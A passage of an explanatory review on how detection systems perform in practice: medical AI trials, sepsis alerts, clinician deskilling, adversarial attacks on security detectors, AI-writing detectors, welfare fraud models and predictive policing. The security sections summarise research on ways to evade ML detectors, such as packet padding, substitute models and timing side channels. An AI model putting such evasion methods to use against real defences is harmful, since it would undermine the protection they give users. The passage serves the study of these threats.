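Mammography causes overdiagnosis even without AI. A UK review estimated overdiagnosis at 11% to 19%, depending on the method, and the reduction in breast cancer deaths from screening at about 20% (cited in Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*).

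In the MASAI trial, AI support led to 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. That drop, which may be due to chance, accounts for only about 15% of the extra detections. Without AI support, the rest might have appeared at the next screening, years later or never.

The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether the extra detections benefit patients. At the interim check, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some low-grade in situ cancers never do, so commentators quoted by medwireNews (2023) asked whether the software was finding harmless disease. Bertolaccini and colleagues consider a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Older mammography software, by contrast, had found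 more in situ cancers but not more invasive ones. However, a small invasive tumour can also grow too slowly to cause harm.

The higher sensitivity does not rule out overdiagnosis, because overdiagnosed cancers count as correct detections. If AI had found 1.4 extra harmless tumours per 1,000 women and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

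Later screening rounds could provide better evidence about overdiagnosis. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the total number of cancers diagnosed in the standard group should catch up as its cancers grow, but if AI causes overdiagnosis, the AI group's total would stay higher. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Some software highlights growths for doctors during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, although many adenomas never would. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The additional adenomas were mainly smaller than 10 mm. The trial did not measure how many patients later developed bowel cancer. A Danish trial,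 *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, also found more adenomas with AI, and no significant difference in how often doctors removed growths that were not precancerous.

### Sepsis alerts

Randomised trials show that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment, but most of the evidence that they save lives comes from weaker designs.

A cluster-randomised trial in a Thai emergency department compared alerts from a machine-learning model with alerts from a conventional set of rules. All staff could see the alert display, so the researchers randomised whole shifts rather than individual patients. Taj and colleagues report that 68.4% of 256 patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour on the model's shifts, compared with 60.1% of 318 on the other shifts, a difference of about one patient in 12. The median time to antibiotics was only four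 minutes shorter on the model's shifts, at 46 minutes rather than 50.

Both groups had an alert, so the trial measures the gain from a better alert rather than the effect of having one. The results could also be biased, because staff knew which alert they had and patients entered the study after the researchers had assigned an alert to each shift. If the model prompted staff to recognise milder cases of sepsis, the two groups of patients would not be fully comparable.

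The MetroHealth trial of Epic's warning randomised 598 individual patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it, and the median time alive and out of hospital in the first 28 days was 24.1 days with the warning and 22.5 without it. The system also sent an automatic message to a pharmacist, and the trial cannot separate the effect of that message from the effect of the warning to doctors.

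#### Why prompt responses are a poor comparison

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients in five US hospitals. Researchers studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the researchers found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

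All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest or responded more slowly when the ward was short of staff. Either could produce a difference in survival between the groups even if confirming an alert had no effect.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 10% will die, and 100 with confusing symptoms, of whom 20% will die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones, but this changes nobody's outcome. Among the 120 confirmed patients, 16 die (13.3%). Among the other 80, 14 die (17.5%). Prompt confirmation therefore appears to lower mortality by 4.2 percentage points.

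Statistical adjustment can remove such a difference only if the records show how clear each case was. The bias could also hide a real benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid both problems by choosing at random which patients' alerts are shown and including every patient in the analysis, however staff respond.

Taj and colleagues rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias. Of the four studies in their review that reported lower mortality, only the Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram warnings was randomised. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) also found inconsistent evidence that emergency-department alerts improve patients' outcomes.

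### Do doctors lose skill?

A detector can help doctors while it is running but weaken their ability to work without it. A trial that tests doctors only with the detector on would not measure this side effect.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, GI & Hepatology News reports.

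A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI and found no significant lasting change in either direction (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The odds ratios in the table divide the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI by the odds before, so a value below 1 means doctors found growths less often afterwards.

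| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 before AI; 1,382 afterwards, with and without it | 5,013 in three phases |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked without AI | While still using it in other examinations | After they had stopped using it |
| Rate without AI, experienced doctors | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
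| Odds ratio, experienced doctors (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Rate without AI, inexperienced doctors | Not studied | 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, inexperienced doctors | Not studied | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither study randomised doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes could explain the results. In Poland, workload rose sharply after AI was introduced. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that this might have caused the drop in detection. In Norway, the doctors gained months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

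The detection rate among the seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because those with low rates did a smaller share of the colonoscopies. Three of the seven had low rates at the start, and their share fell from 44% to 12% by the last phase. The other four doctors' combined rate barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%.

The studies' results for experienced doctors partly conflict. The Norwegian confidence interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate, although the two intervals overlap. But the Norwegian trial measured only larger polyps, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

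Both results could be right if doctors search less carefully while they are used to AI support but recover after it is removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when they used detection software. Neither study fully tests the idea, because the Polish study did not follow doctors after they stopped using AI, and the Norwegian trial did not test them without AI during the months they were using it.

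Inexperienced doctors in Norway benefited while the software was on, finding a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations. It remains uncertain whether learning with AI makes them better or worse later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors. A stronger test would randomly assign many trainees to learn with or without AI, then compare how well they work without it.

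### Why security and policing have few comparable trials

The MASAI trial could measure missed cancers because doctors later diagnosed them when women developed symptoms, whether or not AI had read the mammograms. Security teams rarely have a similarly independent record of missed attacks, so a better detector can increase the number of recorded attacks by finding more of them.

Serious attacks are also rare for any one company. Suppose one company in 1,000 suffers a major breach each year and a new detector halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a trial would need to follow about 47,000 companies in each group for a year. Attackers might also change their methods or move to companies without the detector, so the groups would affect each other.

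Police detectors often cover whole areas, so researchers would have to randomise neighbourhoods rather than people. A city has few neighbourhoods, and officers who respond to alerts in one are not available in another. Recorded shootings are a poor outcome for a trial of gunshot sensors, because the alerts lead police to find more shootings. A city could still switch on the sensors in randomly chosen areas and compare how many gunshot victims from each area reach hospital.

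## What practitioners and incident records report

Trials are rare in computer security, so researchers who want to know how real attackers behave have to either ask the people who run detectors or search records of past incidents. Many practitioners think laboratory experiments concentrate on attacks that criminals seldom use.

### "Real attackers guess"

At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) built on this remark in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, arguing that attackers get past learned detectors with simple tactics, so companies have had little reason to defend against sophisticated ones.

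Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by gradient-based attacks. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

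However, this sample over-represents clumsy attacks, because a page successfully optimised against the detector would get a confident "harmless" score and never reach the experts.

Facebook's spam detector shows why gradients may be of little use even to a skilled attacker. A spammer must get past all four of its layers. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts. Deep learning helps mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The output draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not learn which message gave them away. Lowd and Meek's attack, which typically needed at least 10,000 test messages and a verdict on each, would be very hard to run against such a system.

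A 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors gave participants the feedback that Facebook withholds, and asked them to use as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but a criminal who pays staff by the hour might well prefer the third-place team's method.

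Researchers have given such costs little attention. Four leading security conferences accepted 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of these papers gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone having noticed. Their cases are good evidence that simple methods often suffice, but much weaker evidence that attackers never use anything else.

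### Why network intrusion detectors are hard to attack

The argument is strongest for network intrusion detectors. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) describe the obstacles an attacker faces. An outsider cannot edit the detector's features, only the packets from which software computes them. The changed packets must still travel through the network and do harm. The attacker must also know or guess which features the detector uses, and normally cannot see its scores or verdicts.

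The features also constrain one another. An attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. Other features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker does not control.

elShehaby and Matrawy found three routes in the research literature that might work in practice, each with a drawback.

- An attacker can add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets without knowing anything about the detector. This is cheap, but it can make the traffic easier to detect.
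- An attacker can infer the detector's behaviour from response times, processor use and dropped packets. These signals are noisy, and collecting them takes long access to the network, during which somebody may notice.
- An attacker can train a substitute model and hope that what fools it also fools the real detector. The published version assumed access to half of the target's training data.

They reject a fourth possibility, that the attacker first takes control of the detector and then queries it freely. An intruder with that much power could find a way past the detector by trial and error and would not need gradients.

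#### Does retraining protect a detector?

Retraining a detector every day creates another problem for the attacker, because gradients computed on an earlier version go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy built three detectors, retrained them daily on traffic recorded in 2018, and attacked them with gradients of different ages. The attacker had full access to the model and could change the features directly, which is far more than a real intruder could do. The table shows the share of malicious traffic each detector caught under projected gradient descent, the many-step attack.

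| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Linear model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining helped considerably, although the first network still missed 10% to 14% of the malicious traffic. The paper emphasises overall accuracy, which in one case exaggerates the danger before retraining. With current gradients, the convolutional network fell from 99.7% to 58.4% accuracy but still caught 92% of malicious traffic. Most of its errors were false alarms, because the experiment also altered the harmless traffic. False alarms are of little use to an intruder, except perhaps to exhaust the staff.

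The test covers only three days and an attacker who did not try to anticipate retraining. Retraining did not protect Gmail's file-type model from attacks built on many substitute models, so it may stop an attacker who uses the previous day's gradients but not one who prepares for the model to vary. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect retraining to have little effect on random padding, which does not use gradients.

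### What could make attacks cheaper

The publication of models and the automation of attacks could make sophisticated attacks more common. When Google released the file-type model used in Gmail, it gave outsiders the kind of access that elShehaby and Matrawy consider very unlikely for intrusion detectors.

The access that a white-box attack requires is uncommon but not negligible. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see and do. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it. In 34.6%, they could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model.

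Limits on queries reduce the danger further. About 36% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries and another 16% allowed fewer than 100, while 16% set no limit. At most 24% would have allowed the 10,000 queries in Lowd and Meek's experiment. These figures cover all AI systems, not only detectors, and about a fifth of respondents skipped the question. The figures also include only the access that companies knew they had given, not leaks or break-ins.

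Outsiders may know more about a private model than its owner intends. In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents said they took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can study it, develop attacks against it and try them on the private version. The survey did not measure how often such attacks would work.

A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues argued that the expensive part of cybercrime is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not computing an adversarial input. Language models that write and debug code could reduce that expense. When Carlini and colleagues had models attack published image defences, each attempt cost a few dollars at most. But their agents had the defence's code, and inexpensive automation does not give a criminal access to a detector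 that returns no answers.

The phrase "don't compute gradients" can also be falsely reassuring. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could follow much the same procedure as theirs by trying random changes and keeping the best one. Using gradients mainly reduces the number of trials needed. An attacker with a copy of the model can run as many trials as time and computing power allow, and an incident report might describe the result as guesswork.

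### When a defence is worth its price

Even a real threat may not justify a defence that lowers accuracy. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) compare an ordinary model with one trained to resist attack. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs.

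The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*, which simplifies to 1 − *A* + *Ap*. The robust model's error rate is 1 − *A* + *z*. If all errors do equal harm, the robust model is better only when

*z* < *Ap*.

If a company's model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the company should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. Robust training can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, which makes it harder to justify. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should improve ordinary accuracy and deal with attacks by other means, such as changing the system around the model.

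The conclusion depends on how much harm an attack does. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file-type model from 99% to 97%. If a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary error, that loss would be worthwhile only if more than about 2% of files were attacks. If it did 100 times as much harm, one attack in about 5,000 files would be enough. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. A company can usually estimate its losses from fraud, but it also needs to know how often attackers try, and surveys help very little with that.

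### How many practitioners have met an attack

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28.) Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning (tampering with training data) and two chose adversarial examples. One analyst, more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The study measured preparedness and concern and gives no count of organisations that had been attacked, though it is often cited as evidence of danger.

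The best available count comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that somebody or something had circumvented their AI-based systems.

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Inputs that misled a model | 3 |
| Tampering with a model's training | 2 |
| A data breach or improper access to data | 6 |
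| Another ordinary attack, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

Only five of the 139 respondents (3.6%) described attacks on machine learning, three involving misleading inputs and two involving tampering. Two of the misleading-input cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers flooded a system to improve their chances. In one of the tampering cases, workers who feared automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. At most three respondents, then, described a clearly deliberate attack on a model, and none mentioned gradients.

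Other answers in the questionnaire show that what respondents report depends heavily on what they consider an attack. One respondent wrote that users tested different comments against the company's spam and abuse filters and shared what they learned. This is a black-box attack on a detector, but the respondent mentioned it only when asked about a different threat. Another had seen what looked like poisoning when one family of malware became so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The cause was a badly configured filter.

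The sample could make the reported rate of attacks too high or too low. The researchers recruited partly through online groups, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, whose members may notice attacks more readily. Some people declined because they had no experience of the subject, which would inflate the rate, and one declined over confidentiality, which might lower it. Up to a quarter of the respondents were academics without industry experience, who had fewer opportunities to encounter an attack.

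A newer study adds little to the count. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, five of whom had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, so these five had not necessarily seen an attack. The 12 were volunteers from a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. Even in a random sample, five out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

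In the academic half of the study, 15 students tried to corrupt a practice chatbot through its training data and then rated the exercise as a way of learning, so this half compares attitudes to security education rather than experience of attacks. Among the professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that people with education in security or privacy were more concerned about attacks, while people with education in machine learning were not. If people without a security or privacy background also recognise fewer attacks, surveys of machine-learning engineers will undercount attacks.

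### Incidents and demonstrations

Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed that researchers register new attacks in a shared catalogue, as security teams already do for conventional ones. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, now maintains such a catalogue, called ATLAS. MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, such as a demonstration by researchers.

In one exercise, researchers studied the model in the antivirus product Cylance to find its weakness, then got malware past it by adding text from a harmless program. In one incident, fraudsters in China defeated a tax office's face-recognition check by replacing the phone camera's feed with videos made from photographs, which gave the model the kind of picture it was supposed to accept.

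The Gmail demonstration published in 2025 is an exercise by the same standard. In spring 2026, Microsoft recorded a move of QR codes from PDFs to Word files in real attacks, though the move may not have been a response to detectors.

Counting the entries in a catalogue cannot show how often attacks happen, because researchers publish successful attacks and companies have reasons not to disclose their failures. A successful evasion also triggers no alarm for anyone to investigate, and if the victim later finds the malware, investigators may record only that the detector missed it. To show that someone optimised the file against the detector, an investigator would need the file, the version of the model that classified it and a way to recognise traces of optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on such forensic methods.

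### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Analysts don't see most of the attacks that succeed, and they spend their working day on false alarms. The 9,000 uncertain pages from the phishing detector gave experts about 290 a day to sort.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), the best-known study of analysts' views, surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alarms, and interviewed 21. The figure in the title reflects how practitioners perceive their alarms and is not a measured false-positive rate. Because attacks are rare, that rate could be very low even if 99% of alarms were false.

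Analysts attributed most of these alarms to what the study calls benign triggers, in which the tool correctly recognises the behaviour it was built to find but the behaviour is legitimate. For example, an administrator who scans the company's network for weaknesses does much the same thing as an intruder looking for a way in.

Suppose a tool raises 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are attacks, 900 are benign triggers such as authorised scans, and 90 are recognition errors. Analysts could fairly say that 99% of the alarms are false. A model that recognised the behaviour perfectly would remove only the 90 errors, and 10 of the remaining 910 alarms, or 1.1%, would be attacks. To remove the 900 benign triggers, the tool would need information about who carried out the activity and whether they had permission.

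## Investigations of harm to the people judged

An analyst loses a few minutes when a security tool mistakes an administrator's scan for an intrusion, but people can lose a job, a grade or a benefit payment when a detector wrongly flags them or their work. Journalists and courts have reconstructed some of these cases from emails, official files and the models themselves.

Such an investigation can establish what score a detector gave, what officials did with it and what happened to the person. It can often separate the harm caused by a wrong score from the harm caused by how an institution used the score. It cannot show how often either happens, because cases come to light when someone sues, talks to a reporter or requests records, and investigators miss people who quietly accept a penalty. For example, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud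 over six years, after using an algorithm to build risk profiles, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). To calculate a false-positive rate from that figure, an investigator would also need to know how many honest parents the algorithm scored.

### Writers accused of using AI

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client and learned that several AI detectors had flagged it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that McGraw assured the client she had written it herself, but didn't press the matter. The client hired someone else, and told NPR that she had screened the sample but chose the other writer for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for her samples, but believes she lost the larger job because of the flags.

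An outsider can't verify who wrote the sample or how much the flags influenced the client. The effect on McGraw's writing is clearer. She now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human.

Agreement among several detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist quoted by NPR, said that detectors look for patterns in word choice, punctuation and sentence structure, many of which are also common in human writing. If the detectors rely on similar patterns, one person's style can cause them all to make the same error.

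Published text can cause a different error. Many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is, and treat high predictability as a sign of machine writing. But text from a model's own training data is unusually predictable to that model. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her 2019 book, and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Few accused writers have such good evidence of authorship. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the blogger deBoer describes how a reader accused him of using AI after the detector Pangram marked part of an old post as 100% AI-written. He ran the check himself and got the same result. He knew he had written the post, but also that his word would not convince other people.

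Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the company estimates its false-positive rate at about 1 in 10,000. He acknowledged to NPR that the detector makes mistakes, particularly on short texts. If the estimate is right, most flags will be correct in many settings. For example, if 1% of a million texts are machine-written and the detector catches 90% of those, it would raise 9,000 correct flags and 99 false ones. But 99 people would still be falsely accused, and their flags would look the same as the correct ones. Outside tests of error rates, such as the one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), cannot settle who wrote a particular text either.

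#### A student at Adelphi University

Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, warns that its results may be wrong and that schools should not punish a student based on a score alone. According to NPR (2025), the company considers scores of 20% or lower less reliable and says avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing.

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay that received a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby is autistic and had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support programme. Newsday reports that the university also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. The ruling by Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, sets out what followed:

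- The professor gave the essay a zero and reported Newby for using AI.
- Newby denied it and sent results from two other detectors, both of which put the chance of AI writing at 0%.
- The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. If he did not, the university would block his registration for courses.
- The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. Instead, its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again.
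- Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal two days later and said a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

Adelphi argued in court that it had rational evidence. Marber annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation. The university had also ignored the other detectors' results, denied Newby an adviser and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. A spokeswoman later told Newsday that Adelphi was evaluating the decision.

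The ruling did not decide whether Turnitin's score was wrong. Three detectors gave conflicting results, so at least one was wrong, but the university would have been equally at fault if Turnitin had been right. A more accurate detector would have made such cases rarer, but it would not have made the procedure fair.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch welfare algorithms. Its Smart Check model scored new welfare applications from 0 to 1 and sent those above 0.56 to the enforcement department. A flag did not automatically lead to rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

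An investigation could still burden applicants. Officials could demand their bank statements, summon them and visit their homes, and payments could arrive late. A city adviser told the journalists that more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

#### The training label

The engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled with whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this judgement was subjective. If caseworkers had been harsher on some groups, the model could learn to be harsher on them too.

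The training data also contained far too many positive cases. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model, found that more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. If 7% of real applications deserved investigation, an application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving it.

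The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, though other features can correlate with them. To check for bias, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

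Whether a model looks biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate (wrong flags among people not worth investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

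Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. The figures imply that staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When those shares differ, an imperfect model cannot make every measure equal at once. The difference may reflect past bias, so the table is not enough to determine which group the model treated unfairly.

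The city chose to make the model wrongly flag the same percentage of everyone in each group, because this spreads needless investigations evenly.

#### Reweighting and the live pilot

The engineers then changed how much each training example counted. Among cases labeled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the rest, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between the label and any feature that stood in for nationality.

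On the test data, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, so the city began a live pilot in 2023.

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

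Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed because the pilot was small. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the audit relied on the city to run the tests and return totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

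Staff wanted another year to improve the model, but they could not confidently say that it did not discriminate, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

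Stopping the pilot did not end the bias, because applications went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected to the project for a reason that a less biased model would not have addressed. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

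#### Rotterdam's earlier model

Starting in 2017, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by suspicion of fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model's 315 inputs included age, gender and language skills, which Amsterdam's engineers later left out or tried to avoid. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED reconstructed the model and concluded that it was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Rotterdam told the journalists it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

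According to Lighthouse Reports, some flagged recipients faced home visits in which investigators counted toothbrushes, and small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits. A wrong score could start such an investigation, but officials and welfare rules determined the penalty. The city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors warned of biased results and found that recipients could not tell whether it had flagged them.

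Both cities' models had problems with bias, but Amsterdam measured its model's errors by group and stopped within months of seeing live results.

### Patrols that follow their own records

A welfare model is trained on past investigations, and the city uses its flags to decide whom to investigate next. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback most closely in predictive policing, which uses past records to predict where crimes will happen or who will be involved.

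Harm to individuals is harder to trace when a policing system scores places instead of people. *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, describes a Chicago police commander's unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing crimes. McDaniel had not known that he was on a police risk list, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. PredPol, which scores places, raises an area's predicted crime rate after each recorded incident, and the increase then fades, much as in a model of earthquake aftershocks. Police patrol the areas with the highest predictions, and a resident they stop cannot know whether the officers would have been there without the software.

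Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the results with survey-based estimates of where drug users lived. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the researchers assumed that police would find additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it selected the same places more and more often.

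Drug users may not live where police find drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It adds that the feedback would occur even if the estimates were wrong.

#### Two districts with equal crime

For example, suppose two areas, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in North and 40 in South, perhaps because they used to patrol North more. Each week the police send out 100 patrols, half of which record an incident, and nobody else reports any.

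If patrols follow the records, 60 go to North and record 30 incidents, while 40 go to South and record 20. The totals become 90 and 60, so North still has 60% of the records and gets 60% of the next week's patrols. The table shows the average result after ten weeks.

| How police assign patrols | Records in North | Records in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first week | 60 | 40 | 60% |
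| In proportion to the records | 360 | 240 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 560 | 40 | 93% |
| In proportion, with corrected records | 183 | 163 | 53% |

Assigning patrols in proportion to each district's records never corrects the original error, and it makes the error look better supported because it is now based on 600 records instead of 100. Sending every patrol to the district with the most records makes the error grow.

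In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled patrols sent out in proportion to recorded incidents as draws from an urn. Each ball represents a recorded incident, and its colour shows the district. The colour drawn decides where the officer goes, and finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour. If the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols is random, and the starting balls alone determine how likely each split is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

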